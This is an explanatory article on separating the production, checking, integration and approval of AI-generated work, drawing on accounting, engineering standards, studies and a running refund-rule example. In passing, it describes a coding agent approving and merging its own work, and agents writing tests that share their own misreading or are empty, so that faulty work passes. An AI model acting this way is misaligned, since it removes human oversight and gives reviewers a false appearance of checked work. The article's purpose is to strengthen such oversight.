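# Separating the Production, Checking, Integration and Approval of AI-Generated Work in Organisations

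## The four roles and where the idea of separating them comes from

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to write software, draft reports and legal documents, and prepare decisions about customers, staff and money. Before such work is used, someone or something has to produce it (generation), check it (verification), combine it with whatever it belongs to (integration) and approve it (sign-off). Separating these four roles means giving them to different people, teams or AI systems, so that whoever made a mistake is not the only one who could notice it.

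The idea of separating roles is much older than AI. Accountants and banks developed one version, mainly to guard against fraud, and engineers of spacecraft and weapons developed another, mainly to guard against error.

### What each role receives, does and hands on

| Role | Receives | Does | Hands on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | A request, with any background material and acceptance criteria (conditions, written before the work starts, that the result must meet) | Produces the work, wholly or largely by means of an AI system | A draft, ideally with a note of what changed and why |
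| Verification | The draft and its stated requirements | Checks the draft against the requirements by reading, testing or recalculating | A list of faults, or the draft with evidence that it passed |
| Integration | Checked work, and the current state of the system, document or ledger it will join | Combines the two and checks the combination | A combined version, ready for a decision |
| Sign-off | The combined version and the evidence from the checks | Decides whether the organisation may use the work | A recorded decision by a named person, who answers for it |

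Integration is a separate role because two pieces of work can each pass their checks and still fail when combined. For example, one chapter of a report may give sales in thousands and the next in millions. Both chapters are correct, but adding their figures without converting the units gives a wrong total.

Approval differs from the other three roles because it requires someone who can be held accountable. Software can produce, check and integrate work, and it can record an approval, but nobody can discipline it or make it pay for damage. A person therefore holds this role, and in some fields the law specifies who.

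Suppose an online shop's software refunds the list price of every returned item, so a customer who bought at a discount gets back more than they paid. The operations manager asks the shop's coding agent to change the rule so that customers get back what they paid. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps using tools, in this case a code editor.) The agent finds the lines that calculate refunds, rewrites them and reports that it has finished. The change is only a few lines long, but it determines how much the shop refunds on every return, and the payment system, the sales accounts and the emails to customers all depend on that amount.

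### Verification and validation

Validation, which is closely related to verification, checks that the requirements, and the work built to them, serve the real need. NASA's *SWE-141*, a handbook page on independent checking, describes verification as checking that the system is built "correctly" and validation as checking that it is the "right" system.

The refund rule shows how the two can differ. Suppose the shop runs a three-for-two offer. A customer takes three shirts, and the software records two at full price and the third at zero. The customer then returns the two full-price shirts, gets all the money back and keeps the third. The new code passes verification against the manager's request because it refunded exactly what the customer paid for each item, but the shop has given away a shirt. The fault is in the requirement, and only somebody who knows what the shop wanted from the rule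 is likely to find it.

Practitioners do not always separate verification from validation. *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, an early-1990s National Academies study of the Space Shuttle's software, defined both terms and then noted that software teams treated them as a single activity. Combining them does little harm when the people who write the code also know the business, but it is riskier when an agent works from a one-sentence request and a second tool checks the result against the same sentence.

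### Accounting and banking: separation against fraud

Segregation of duties is the control principle that no single actor may carry a consequential transaction through all its stages. Accountants usually divide a transaction into four functions: authorising (deciding that a payment may go ahead), custody (holding the money or goods), recording (making the entry in the books) and reconciling (comparing the books with an outside record such as a bank statement). An employee who authorises payments and also keeps the books can pay a supplier that does not exist and write the entry that hides it. If someone else keeps the books, the same theft needs an accomplice. The University of North Texas' *Procedures for Segregation of Duties* forbids managers to give any employee the ability to complete more than one of the four functions, and applies the rule to operational processes as well as to money.

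Hay (1993), in *Internal control*, traces how the accounting profession defined internal control. In 1936 the American Institute of Accountants defined "internal check and control" as measures to protect a company's cash and other assets and to check the clerical side of its bookkeeping. A fraud at the drug company McKesson and Robbins then exposed failures in auditing, and in 1949 the Institute widened the definition to include operational efficiency and compliance with management's policies.

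Scandal was only part of the reason. Hay also found accountants of the period saying that companies had grown too large for auditing every transaction to be worth the cost, and that the war had left audit firms short of staff. Auditors who could no longer check everything began to rely on how the company had arranged its own work. Software teams that use AI are now in a similar position. But critics warned that the broad definition could increase auditors' legal liability, and in 1958 the profession split it in two and accepted primary responsibility only for the accounting half.

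Banks apply the principle to single transactions and call it maker-checker. One employee, the maker, enters a payment. A second, the checker, compares it with the customer's instruction and releases it. The banking software does not let makers release their own entries. The Personal MBA, a business primer, describes the older paper version, in which any payment above a set amount needs two authorised signatures.

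Barings, a British merchant bank, is the standard example of what happens when duties are not separated. Its trader Nick Leeson ran a dealing desk and also controlled the back office, the department that records and settles trades. IIA-Australia, the professional body for internal auditors in Australia, points out that this gave him ample opportunity to falsify the reports on his own dealing. The bank failed in 1995 after unauthorised trading had lost it more than US$1 billion. IIA-Australia allows that Barings may have designed its controls properly, but a good design was of little use once one man held both jobs. In 1998 the banking supervisors on the Basel Committee issued common guidance, the *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations*, which is still current.

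Advocates of segregation of duties acknowledge its limits. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets the internal control rules for federal agencies in its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), which took effect with fiscal year 2026. GAO warns that segregation of duties cannot rule out fraud, because two employees may collude. Where an office has too few people to divide the work, GAO asks the office's managers to design another control.

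GAO also extends the principle from accounting to software. It says that changes to an agency's information technology should go through a formal process of authorisation, documentation, testing and independent review, and that no one person should control all the critical stages. It also suggests separating the design, testing and implementation of new systems. This is close to the four roles, although the roles match the accounting functions only loosely. Authorising corresponds to sign-off and reconciling to verification, while custody is closest to the power to change the live system.

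### Engineering: separation against honest mistakes

Engineers worried instead about honest mistakes, because a developer who has misunderstood a problem will usually test the program with the same misunderstanding. Independent verification and validation (IV&V) gives the checking to people outside the development team. IEEE (2005), the engineers' professional and standards body, defines IV&V in an annex to its standard 1012 by three kinds of independence.

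Technical independence means that the checkers take no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem. They also use their own test tools, or first test any tool they share with the developers, because a faulty shared tool can hide an error from both groups. Managerial independence puts the checking in a separate organisation, which chooses what to examine, by what methods and when. The organisation reports its findings to the developers and the programme's managers at the same time, without asking the developers' permission. Financial independence takes the checking budget out of the developers' control, so that they cannot use it to cover overruns when a project is late.

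Few projects have all three in full. IEEE describes five common arrangements and grades each one.

| Form | Who checks | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | Separate staff with their own budget, reporting to the main contractor that also runs development | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
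| Integrated | A separate organisation working side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | The developer's own organisation, preferably with different staff | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | Colleagues within the development organisation, mainly for adherence to procedure | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

These grades are matters of judgement. IEEE rates the modified form as financially independent because the project sets aside a separate budget for checking. The National Academies committee looked at much the same arrangement and stressed that the organisation directing the developers also funded and directed the checkers. In the Shuttle programme, the safety office at the Johnson Space Center was managerially independent because it reported to the centre's director, who was outside the programme. It was not financially independent,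 because part of its funding for the work came from the programme.

Air Force representatives told the committee that IV&V had found errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, and that a capable checking team made developers more careful. But they also said that findings arrive later when the checkers are further removed from the daily work. They spoke from experience and gave no figures, but this delay explains why IEEE lists an integrated form. The current edition of the standard, from IEEE (2025), covers systems and hardware as well as software. NASA still requires all three kinds of independence for its human spaceflight projects and for projects costing more than $1 billion.

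For AI-generated work, independence is the degree to which a checker's errors, information and incentives differ from the producer's. Technical independence concerns errors and information, while managerial and financial independence concern incentives. Incentives matter even when the checker is software, because people write its instructions, decide when it runs and can switch it off. If those people are under pressure to ship the refund rule by Friday, the checker still lacks managerial independence.

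### How a change gets into shared software

Much of the evidence on separating the roles comes from software, so a few terms need explaining. A program starts as a set of text files. A team keeps one shared copy of these files, with a history of every change, and produces from it the program that customers use. A programmer or an agent who wants to change the program works on a private copy and then opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the shared code, held open for review. The closest office equivalent is a document with tracked changes sent round for comment. Reviewers see the old and new lines together and can concentrate on what differs.

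Opening a pull request usually starts an automated build. A server adds the proposed change to the shared code, assembles a working program and runs the team's tests. Each test feeds in a known case and compares the program's output with the expected one. A test of the refund rule might enter a shirt with a list price of £20 that sold for £15, and check that the refund is £15. The build then reports a pass or a failure.

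In code review, someone other than the author reads the change. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, describe it as a lighter process that developed from code inspection, in which a team with a moderator and other assigned roles met to go through the code. Today reviewers attach written comments to particular lines, the author revises, and the reviewers accept or reject the change. Teams use review both to find defects and to spread knowledge of the code beyond its author. After the reviewers accept the change, somebody merges it into the shared code. Release to customers may follow immediately or weeks later.

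A pull request hands work from the generation role to the verification role, and the merge belongs to integration. Sign-off is harder to locate because many teams use the same "approve" button for both "I have read this and found no fault" and "we may use this", and the record does not show which the reviewer meant.

### What AI changes

These arrangements developed when people did the work. Producing it took time, so it tended to reach the checkers at a pace they could manage. Anyone who wanted to take something through every stage alone needed unusual access, as Leeson had.

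An agent with wide enough permissions could fill all four roles itself. In the shop, it could write the refund rule, write and run the tests, approve its own pull request and merge it within minutes. Some companies already work roughly this way. Newman and colleagues cite the software firm StrongDM, whose instructions to its agents forbid human review of the code.

AI has made work easier to produce, but the human part of checking it still takes effort. *The Verification Shift* (2026), an opinion piece from the Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation that offers no data, argues that a useful check takes time from experienced employees who understand the work well enough to challenge it. It also concedes that AI can sometimes check AI, especially where correctness is formally defined. Agents have made tests of this kind, such as those of the £15 shirt, easier to write and run, but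 the tests don't replace knowing about the three-for-two offer.

Reviewers' work may be moving in that direction. Newman and colleagues surveyed developers at one large software company in July and August 2026. Of the 322 who answered questions on how review had changed since AI-assisted coding arrived, 56% said they now put more effort into verifying that a change addresses the right problem (validation in the sense used above), and 15% disagreed. These figures are self-reports from a single company, and they don't measure whether reviewers' effort has in fact increased or how well they validate changes.

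The older rules also assume that the actors are people. GAO's rule on critical stages, for example, refers to "one individual". A shop could divide the writing, testing and merging of the refund rule among three separately named agents and appear to have separated the roles. But if all three run on the same model, work from the manager's one sentence and take their settings from the same team, they will probably all miss the free shirt.

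## Deciding how far to separate the roles

Each extra person adds time and cost, and most AI-generated work does not justify assigning production, checking, integration and approval to four different people. A manager who asks an AI system to reword a notice for the staff kitchen can read the result and pin it up without consulting anyone. An AI-generated refund rule needs more care, because a mistake in it would recur with every return. Organisations therefore have to decide, for each kind of work, how many people should handle it and which roles one person may hold.

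### Rating the work

How far to separate the roles depends mainly on how much harm an error would do, how many people it would affect, whether anyone could undo it, and how easily someone could check the work beforehand.

The harm an error could do is best estimated by multiplying the cost of one error by the number of people or transactions it would reach before somebody noticed. If the new refund rule overpays by only £5 an item, but customers return 400 items a week and the fault goes unnoticed for five weeks, the shop loses £10,000. The estimate should describe a bad case rather than a typical one. Holloway and Graydon (2018) explain in *Explicate '78* that the guidance for aircraft software takes this approach, grading a program by the worst effect its misbehaviour could have on the aircraft.

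Undoing an error means undoing its consequences as well as the work itself. A developer can restore the old refund code in minutes, but the shop would struggle to recover money that customers have already received.

Work is easier to check when it has a right answer that somebody else can find. A second person can recalculate a refund, but a sales forecast can't be compared with actual sales on the day it goes out, and only an experienced reader is likely to spot its weak assumptions.

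These ratings lead to one of the four tiers in the table further down:

1. Multiply the cost of one error by its likely reach, and use the result to find the starting tier.
2. Move up one tier if nobody could fully undo the damage.
3. Move up one tier if only an expert could tell whether the work is right.
4. Name the holders of the roles before the work starts.

Work on the refund rule starts in Tier 2 because the sales department could absorb a loss of £10,000. It moves to Tier 3 because the shop could not get all the money back, and it stays there because any employee who knows the shop's offers could work out the right refund for a sample of orders.

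The rating applies to a kind of change, not to a whole project or agent. The same coding agent might correct spelling in product descriptions at Tier 1 and change refunds at Tier 3.

Recent guidance on AI agents uses similar factors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human decisions to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of an agent's action. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes letting automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions, while people review any that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence. These are recommendations rather than measured results, and each organisation still has to choose its own cut-offs.

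### Four tiers of separation

| Tier | Damage from an unnoticed error (starting point) | Who holds the roles | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trivial | One person directs the AI system, checks the result, puts it in place and approves it | A notice for the staff kitchen |
| 2 | A loss that one department could absorb | One holder generates and integrates; another verifies and signs off | A monthly sales report for managers |
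| 3 | A loss that the whole organisation would feel | One holder generates; another verifies and integrates; a third signs off | The refund rule, after the adjustment for money the shop cannot recover |
| 4 | Death or injury, insolvency or a serious breach of the law | Four separate holders; the verifier also has a separate manager and budget | Software that controls a medical pump |

An AI agent and the person instructing it count as one holder of the generation role, because someone who gives wrong instructions is unlikely to notice the fault in the result. In the shop, the operations manager and the coding agent generate the refund rule together. A developer verifies and merges it, and the finance manager, who knows about the three-for-two offer, approves it.

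Two agents running on the same model should also count as one holder. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that majority voting among programs from a single model gave less than 30% of the reliability gain it would have given if the programs had failed independently.

Safety engineers have long graded independence this way. Rapita Systems, a vendor of testing tools for aircraft software, lists how many objectives a developer must meet at each level of DO-178C, the guidance that Holloway and Graydon analysed. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives, 33 of which require independence. Level C, for software whose failure could be major, has 62 objectives, only 8 of which require it. Going from Level C to Level A adds 9 objectives but 25 requirements for independence,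 so much of the extra rigour lies in who does the work.

IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related control systems, applies the same principle to safety assessors. Intertek (2026), a testing and certification company, explains that separate roles and peer review within one organisation may be enough at the lower safety levels. At the higher levels, the standard increasingly calls for assessors who work under different management or for a different organisation.

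### Which roles to keep apart

Generation and sign-off are the roles that conflict most. A producer who also signs off will approve their own misunderstanding of a request in good faith, and a dishonest producer can approve anything. Banks' maker-checker rule separates these two roles even when only two people handle a payment. *ContextNest* (2026), a design for controlling which documents AI agents may rely on, applies the rule to documents. In its governed mode, nobody can publish a version they wrote, even if they have a reviewer's rights. The software enforces this when a document's status changes, so altering the user interface does not bypass it. A lighter mode, closer to Tier 1, lets one author write and publish.

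The other serious conflict arises when the producer writes the only tests. Suppose a customer buys a £15 shirt with a £10 gift voucher and £5 by card. The agent takes "what they paid" to mean the card payment, so it writes code that refunds £5 and a test that expects £5. The test passes even though the customer has lost the value of the voucher. An agent's own tests are still useful for catching slips in the code, but somebody else has to supply at least some of the expected answers, preferably before seeing the agent's code.

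Verification and sign-off conflict less, and a small team can give both to one person, as in Tier 2, though an approver with a deadline may cut short their own checking. For consequential work, *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) separates the teams that produce evidence about an AI system, the auditors who verify it, and the board or committee that sets the standard for acceptance. As in a financial audit, no group controls both the evidence and the decision.

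The same person can usually handle both verification and integration at little risk. Both involve looking for faults in work that someone else produced, and a developer who has just checked a change knows what to watch for when merging it. The merge can still introduce faults, so the automated build should test the combined version and the approver should see the result.

The European railway rules allow this combination. The older standard, EN 50128, lets the verifier also act as integrator and tester, according to the text reproduced on a Chinese web page, *3章 软件管理与组织* ("Software management and organisation"). The validator may also do the verification if another competent person, as independent as the validator, reviews the verification documents and an outside assessor accepts the arrangement. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), which replaced the older standard, still has a clause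 on the independence of roles.

The same party can also generate and integrate the work, as long as someone else checks the combined version. Many software teams let authors merge their own changes once a colleague has approved them.

Small organisations may not have enough people for the tier they need. GAO advises short-staffed offices to use a different control in place of separation, but doesn't specify which one. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) suggests several for small teams and open-source projects, including independent maintainers, separate access keys, outside audit services and observers with read-only access to the records. A shop with two employees could ask its accountant to approve changes to refunds and give the accountant the only login that can release them.

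### How much a second check adds

A second check is worth adding only if it catches errors that the existing check misses. Suppose a junior reviewer misses a share *a* of the errors and a senior reviewer misses a share *b*. If their misses are independent, the senior reviewer also misses a share *b* of the errors that the junior missed, so both miss a share *a* × *b* of all errors.

In practice some errors are harder to see than others, and both reviewers tend to miss the hard ones. To allow for this, give each error a score of 1 from a reviewer who misses it and 0 from a reviewer who catches it. The junior reviewer's scores have an average of *a* and a standard deviation of √(*a*(1−*a*)), and the senior reviewer's have an average of *b* and a standard deviation of √(*b*(1−*b*)). Let *m* be the share of errors that both miss. The correlation *r* between the two sets of scores is the excess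 of *m* over *a* × *b*, divided by the product of the standard deviations:

*r* = (*m* − *a* × *b*) / √(*a*(1−*a*)*b*(1−*b*))

Rearranging this gives the joint miss rate:

*m* = *a* × *b* + *r* × √(*a*(1−*a*)*b*(1−*b*))

Suppose a junior reviewer who misses 30% of errors and a senior reviewer who misses 20% both check the same 100 faulty changes. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss an error is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so 6 errors escape. If their misses are correlated at *r* = 0.5, the correlation adds 0.5 × √(0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 0.09, to that chance, so about 15 errors escape.

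| Correlation between misses | Errors that both miss | Extra errors stopped by adding the senior reviewer to the junior | Extra errors stopped by adding the junior reviewer to the senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 24 | 14 |
| 0.25 | 11 | 19 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| 0.76 (the highest possible here) | 20 | 10 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the junior reviewer misses every error that the senior misses, so adding the junior does not reduce the number of missed errors. This is the highest possible correlation, because two reviewers together cannot miss more errors than the better one misses alone.

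In the table, at a correlation of 0.5, halving the senior reviewer's miss rate to 10% would stop about 5 more errors, while keeping the same two reviewers and removing the correlation would stop about 9. Giving reviewers different information, or different questions to answer, may therefore be a better use of money than finding a better reviewer.

An organisation pays for a second check on sound changes as well as faulty ones. Suppose the shop makes 1,000 changes a year, of which 100 are faulty, and the junior reviewer already checks them all. Adding the senior reviewer at £20 a change costs £20,000. If the two reviewers' misses are independent, the second check stops 24 errors and pays for itself once the average error costs more than about £830. At a correlation of 0.5 it stops 15, and the break-even point rises to about £1,300. The check is easily worth the expense if the typical error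 is a refund rule that loses £10,000, but not if it is a misspelt product description. If only 10 of the 1,000 changes were faulty, each break-even figure would be ten times higher.

This calculation leaves out false alarms and waiting time, both of which make the second check more expensive. It also needs real miss rates, which an organisation can estimate by planting known errors. The correlation is harder to establish, especially where failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that, for life-critical software, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

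### Evidence that separate producers make the same mistakes

Engineers once hoped to get independence by keeping people apart. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. The programs then run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that the cost of writing everything several times kept the method rare, although critical systems did use related designs. Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red if their outputs differed.

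The classic test of this hope is a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each to write a program that decides from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a separate reference program that had already run several million cases.

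Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, at their individual rates, we would expect this to have happened on about 126 tests. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

Programs from the two universities had mistakes in common. Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in all and estimated that about half involved two or more programs. One shared mistake was in geometry. To find out whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them, which is 180 degrees if that point lies between the other two and zero if it lies at an end. More than one student forgot one of these cases. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with others.

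Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier project had used and corrected. They thought that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that ordinary testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. They limited their conclusion to the one small program they had studied, and said that the result did not make N-version programming useless. Supporters of the method still attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* Knight and Leveson accused them of misreporting it.

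Programs written by coding agents also tend to fail together. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 agent-written programs and counted 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

The experiment tested only people who produce work, but a checker who works out the answer afresh from the same request is doing much the same task, and is likely to go wrong in the same places. A separate checker is free of the producer's stake in the work and some of the producer's blind spots, but still faces the parts of the problem that are difficult for everyone. To get those parts right, the checker needs something the producer lacked, which in the shop could be a list of past returns with the correct refunds,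 or experience of running the three-for-two offer.

### One published scheme: the Human–AI Integration Framework

In *HAIF*, Bara (2026) proposes the Human–AI Integration Framework to turn ratings of this kind into rules for daily work. A team rates each task on four points: how well defined it is, how easily someone can verify the result, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI system has done this kind of task before. A decision matrix then assigns the task to a tier. Higher-numbered tiers give the AI system more freedom, with less human checking.

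| Tier | What the AI system does | How people check | Cycles before promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Assisted | Helps a person who does the work | As part of the person's own work | 3 |
| 2, Supervised | Produces the work | Full review before delivery | 5 |
| 3, Autonomous, monitored | Produces the work | Samples afterwards, starting at 20%, with automated checks | 8 |
| 4, Autonomous, bounded | Works alone within set limits | Monitoring of the limits and periodic audits | None |

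If a task is well defined and easy to verify, and the AI system has a mature record at it, the task goes to Tier 4 when errors have minor consequences, Tier 3 when they have moderate ones and Tier 2 when they have severe ones. Bara rules out using the AI system for some high-consequence work, such as tasks that are poorly defined or hard to verify. Every output must have a named human owner, who is accountable for it even if they haven't read it.

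A task needs at least 16 successful cycles to move up from Tier 1 to Tier 4, which takes about seven months for a team working in two-week cycles. A critical error demotes the task immediately, and any team member can demote it without asking permission. These rules guard against loosening checks after a few good weeks.

It is also useful to consider the AI system's track record alongside the four ratings given earlier. The Singapore Consensus holds that organisations can relax approval requirements as agents prove reliable. A team could start an unfamiliar kind of work one tier higher than the ratings indicate, and move it down after a run of clean results.

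Nobody has shown that the framework works. Bara leaves testing it in real organisations to future work, and calls the cycle counts and sampling rates reasoned estimates. The demonstration uses an imaginary six-person team, so its figure of about 45 extra minutes per two-week cycle is also an estimate. The example departs from the matrix in at least one place. The matrix bars AI systems with an "emerging" record from high-consequence work, but the imaginary team lets such a system help write a script that moves live customer data, a task the team rates as high-consequence.

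The framework also ties the separation of roles to team size instead of risk. In a team of one or two, people check their own work against a list. Members of teams of three to seven take turns reviewing each other's work, and only larger departments put different people in charge of validation and integration. A lone consultant could therefore produce, check and approve high-consequence work without a second person seeing it. An organisation can use the ratings to decide how closely to check a task, but it needs a separate rule for who may do the checking.

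### The case against separation

The most obvious objection to separating the roles is delay. Work waits at every handover, and the problem it was meant to fix continues in the meantime. The shop's old software refunds £5 too much on each discounted item returned. At 400 such returns a week, delaying the new rule for an extra week of review costs £2,000. The Air Force likewise complains that independent checkers report late. AI makes the delay worse because agents can produce work much faster than reviewers can check it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a maximum load for each reviewer, above which the organisation must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or find more reviewers. This limit protects the quality of the checks but allows work to be delayed.

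Separation can also weaken responsibility. With four people involved, the producer may expect the checker to find any mistake, while the checker may assume that the approver will look at the whole. Bara argues that if a process rather than a person is accountable, nobody has enough reason to keep checking carefully. Naming an approver partly solves this, but only if that person has time to review the work and the authority to reject it.

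Checkers who rely on each other do more damage, because the organisation still appears to have two checks. Suppose both reviewers in the earlier example are less careful because they know someone else will look, and each now misses 45% of errors. Even if their misses are independent, about 20 of the 100 faulty changes escape, as many as the senior reviewer would have missed working carefully alone. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, about 33 escape, which is more than either reviewer would have missed working carefully alone.

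These miss rates are invented, but the pattern is plausible. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a 2026 paper, warns that too many approval requests lead people to approve mechanically, while with too few, people may be consulted only after an irreversible step. It asks for the owner's renewed approval only for consequential actions such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, and describes the right number of requests as an open research question. *How Many Professionals Work in Functional Safety?*, by the safety consultancy Risknowlogy, adds that separate roles create only the appearance of control if the people in them are not competent.

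These objections apply most to adding approvers who have nothing new to contribute, and less to adding a second reviewer who knows something the first does not, answers a different question and records a verdict before seeing anyone else's. If only one employee understands the three-for-two offer, the shop will gain more by giving that person an hour to review the refund rule than by getting two more signatures from people who have never run a promotion.

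## Preparing AI-generated work so that others can check it

Reviewers can do little to check AI-generated work until they know what it should do, why someone wanted it and how it has been tested. The person who instructed the AI system (the requester) can usually tell them this in a few minutes. In the shop, the requester is the operations manager. A requester can prepare work for checking in six steps: write acceptance criteria before generation, limit the size of each piece, read and test the result, explain its purpose, record how AI contributed, and attach evidence of testing.

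### What reviewers say AI has changed

The survey by Newman and colleagues, which supplied the earlier figures on validation, also covers the burdens that AI puts on reviewers. The researchers, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, first interviewed 24 developers at a company they do not name, most of them chosen for their heavy review load, and used the answers to write the survey. They emailed it to 28,130 people who had recently commented on code, and analysed 2,590 responses, a response rate of 9%. Only people who had worked as developers before AI-assisted coding saw the questions comparing work before and after its arrival, and each saw only some of those questions. Between 282 and 317 people answered each question in this table.

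| What reviewers encountered | More often since AI | Less often since AI |
|---|---|---|
| A change that was too large or touched too many files | 60% | 13% |
| An author who could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| A review less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| Extra time spent working out a poorly explained change | 42% | 25% |
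| Code that looked right but was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
| No evidence of adequate testing | 34% | 34% |
| A description that lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

Written descriptions seem to have improved while authors have become less able to answer questions. A likely reason is that agents now write the descriptions, so a good one no longer shows that the author understands the change. One interviewee complained that authors, when asked about a choice, reply that "AI just did this and I left it like that."

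Reviewers also struggle with the amount of work. Of the 825 people who compared their ability to keep up with the volume and pace of review, 56% found keeping up harder than before AI and 22% found it easier. Newman and colleagues tried four measures of how much respondents used AI for review or saw its comments, and none was associated with an easier workload. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are the most likely to try it. Yet 78% of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster. AI may shorten each review while the number of reviews grows.

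The interview and survey results differed in places. Interviewees complained of repeated mistakes, ignored comments and authors who wasted their time, but survey respondents more often said these problems had become rarer. The interviewees had heavier review loads, and some worked on old code that AI handles badly, so they may have seen the worst cases. They also said that AI-written descriptions left out the reasons for a change and that AI-written tests could be empty. The survey found fewer problems with descriptions and no overall change in evidence of testing, although the paper's text says both had improved.

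The researchers then asked which strategies, apart from AI review, had helped most. Each respondent could pick two. These are the ones that fall mainly to the producer:

| Strategy | Had used it or seen it used | Picked it as one of the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own work before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Reviewers get more context on the author's intent | 36% | 26% |
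| Work must be ready before anyone requests a review | 41% | 15% |
| The team blocks changes above a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% |
| Reviewers get more context on how the author made the change, including any use of AI | 18% | 10% |

Few respondents had encountered the last two strategies, which helps explain their low scores. The scores are again opinions from a single company, where employees have unusually wide access to AI tools. Nobody measured whether self-review or a statement of intent led reviewers to catch more errors.

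### Writing acceptance criteria before generation

An AI system that receives an incomplete request will often guess the missing details instead of asking. Acceptance criteria settle those details in advance and give the reviewer a separate standard to check the finished work against.

Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, tested how detailed the criteria need to be. They asked 72 people trained in software requirements to each use ChatGPT to complete one of two small programming tasks, such as suggesting free meeting times. A third started straight away. Another third first filled in a short template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, constraints and assumptions, with acceptance criteria in the form "given this situation, when this happens, then expect this result". The rest filled in a longer template that also asked for rules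 that must always hold, forbidden behaviour, unusual cases and how to choose between valid answers. Onagh and Nayebi then ran 33 tests that the participants had not seen.

Programs written without a template failed an average of 21.5 tests. The short template reduced this only to 19.7, but the longer one reduced it to 11.4, a fall of 47%. Even then, only one of the 24 programs passed every test.

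The hidden tests covered much the same things as the longer template, which may have favoured that template. The participants also used the free version of GPT-4o, an old model that may guess worse than current ones. In an analysis that adjusted for the task, the benefit was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The longer template also made people more cautious. Those without a template overestimated the share of tests their programs would pass by about 23 percentage points, while those with the longer one underestimated it by about 22. Their estimates were no more accurate, but underestimating is safer when handing work to a reviewer.

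Criteria for the refund rule might look like this:

| Kind of criterion | Refund rule |
|---|---|
| Required behaviour | Refund what the customer paid for each returned item, including any part paid with a gift voucher |
| Must always hold | Refunds on an order never add up to more than the customer paid for it |
| Must never happen | The same return produces two refunds because the payment system sent the request twice |
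| Unusual case | A customer buys three £15 shirts for the price of two and returns two of them. The shop spreads the £30 evenly over the three shirts, so the refund is £20 |
| Choice between valid answers | If the customer paid by both card and voucher and returns only some items, refund the card first |
| Missing information | If there is no record of the payment, refund nothing and pass the return to a member of staff |

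The operations manager needs the finance manager's help with the line about three shirts before the agent starts. This catches the fault early, but the finance manager will also approve the finished rule and may then overlook anything the criteria left out. Comparing the results with real past returns is a check that does not depend on either manager's memory.

Some criteria apply to many tasks, so a team can write them once and reuse them. In *Specification Before Generation*, Dhuri (2026) gave five AI models 50 programming tasks, including a partial refund, with and without a standard 267-word statement of such criteria. The statement included rules for handling money exactly and for preventing a repeated request from taking effect twice. Automated checkers found fewer defects in all five models' code when the task included the statement. A separate security scanner, which Dhuri had not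 designed around the statement, found 11 medium or serious problems in the code written with the statement and 53 in the code written without it.

Dhuri was testing his own template, and other researchers have not yet reviewed the work. The checkers looked for particular kinds of defect in the code, so code that passed could still calculate a refund incorrectly. The agent would not have learned about the three-for-two offer from general rules about money.

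### Limiting the size of each piece

In the survey by Newman and colleagues, large changes are the burden that has grown most. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people with experience of code review in 31 countries. When asked what would make them postpone or skip an AI-generated change, 51% picked a very large one that the author had not divided into clear parts.

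A requester should divide work by purpose before considering its size. Suppose the agent changes the refund rule, renames items throughout the shop's software, and rewrites the email that confirms a return. The renaming may touch forty files and make it easy to miss the few lines that determine how much the shop refunds. The requester can have the agent submit the renaming separately and drop the new email, which nobody asked for. The team can then reject or reverse either remaining change without losing the other.

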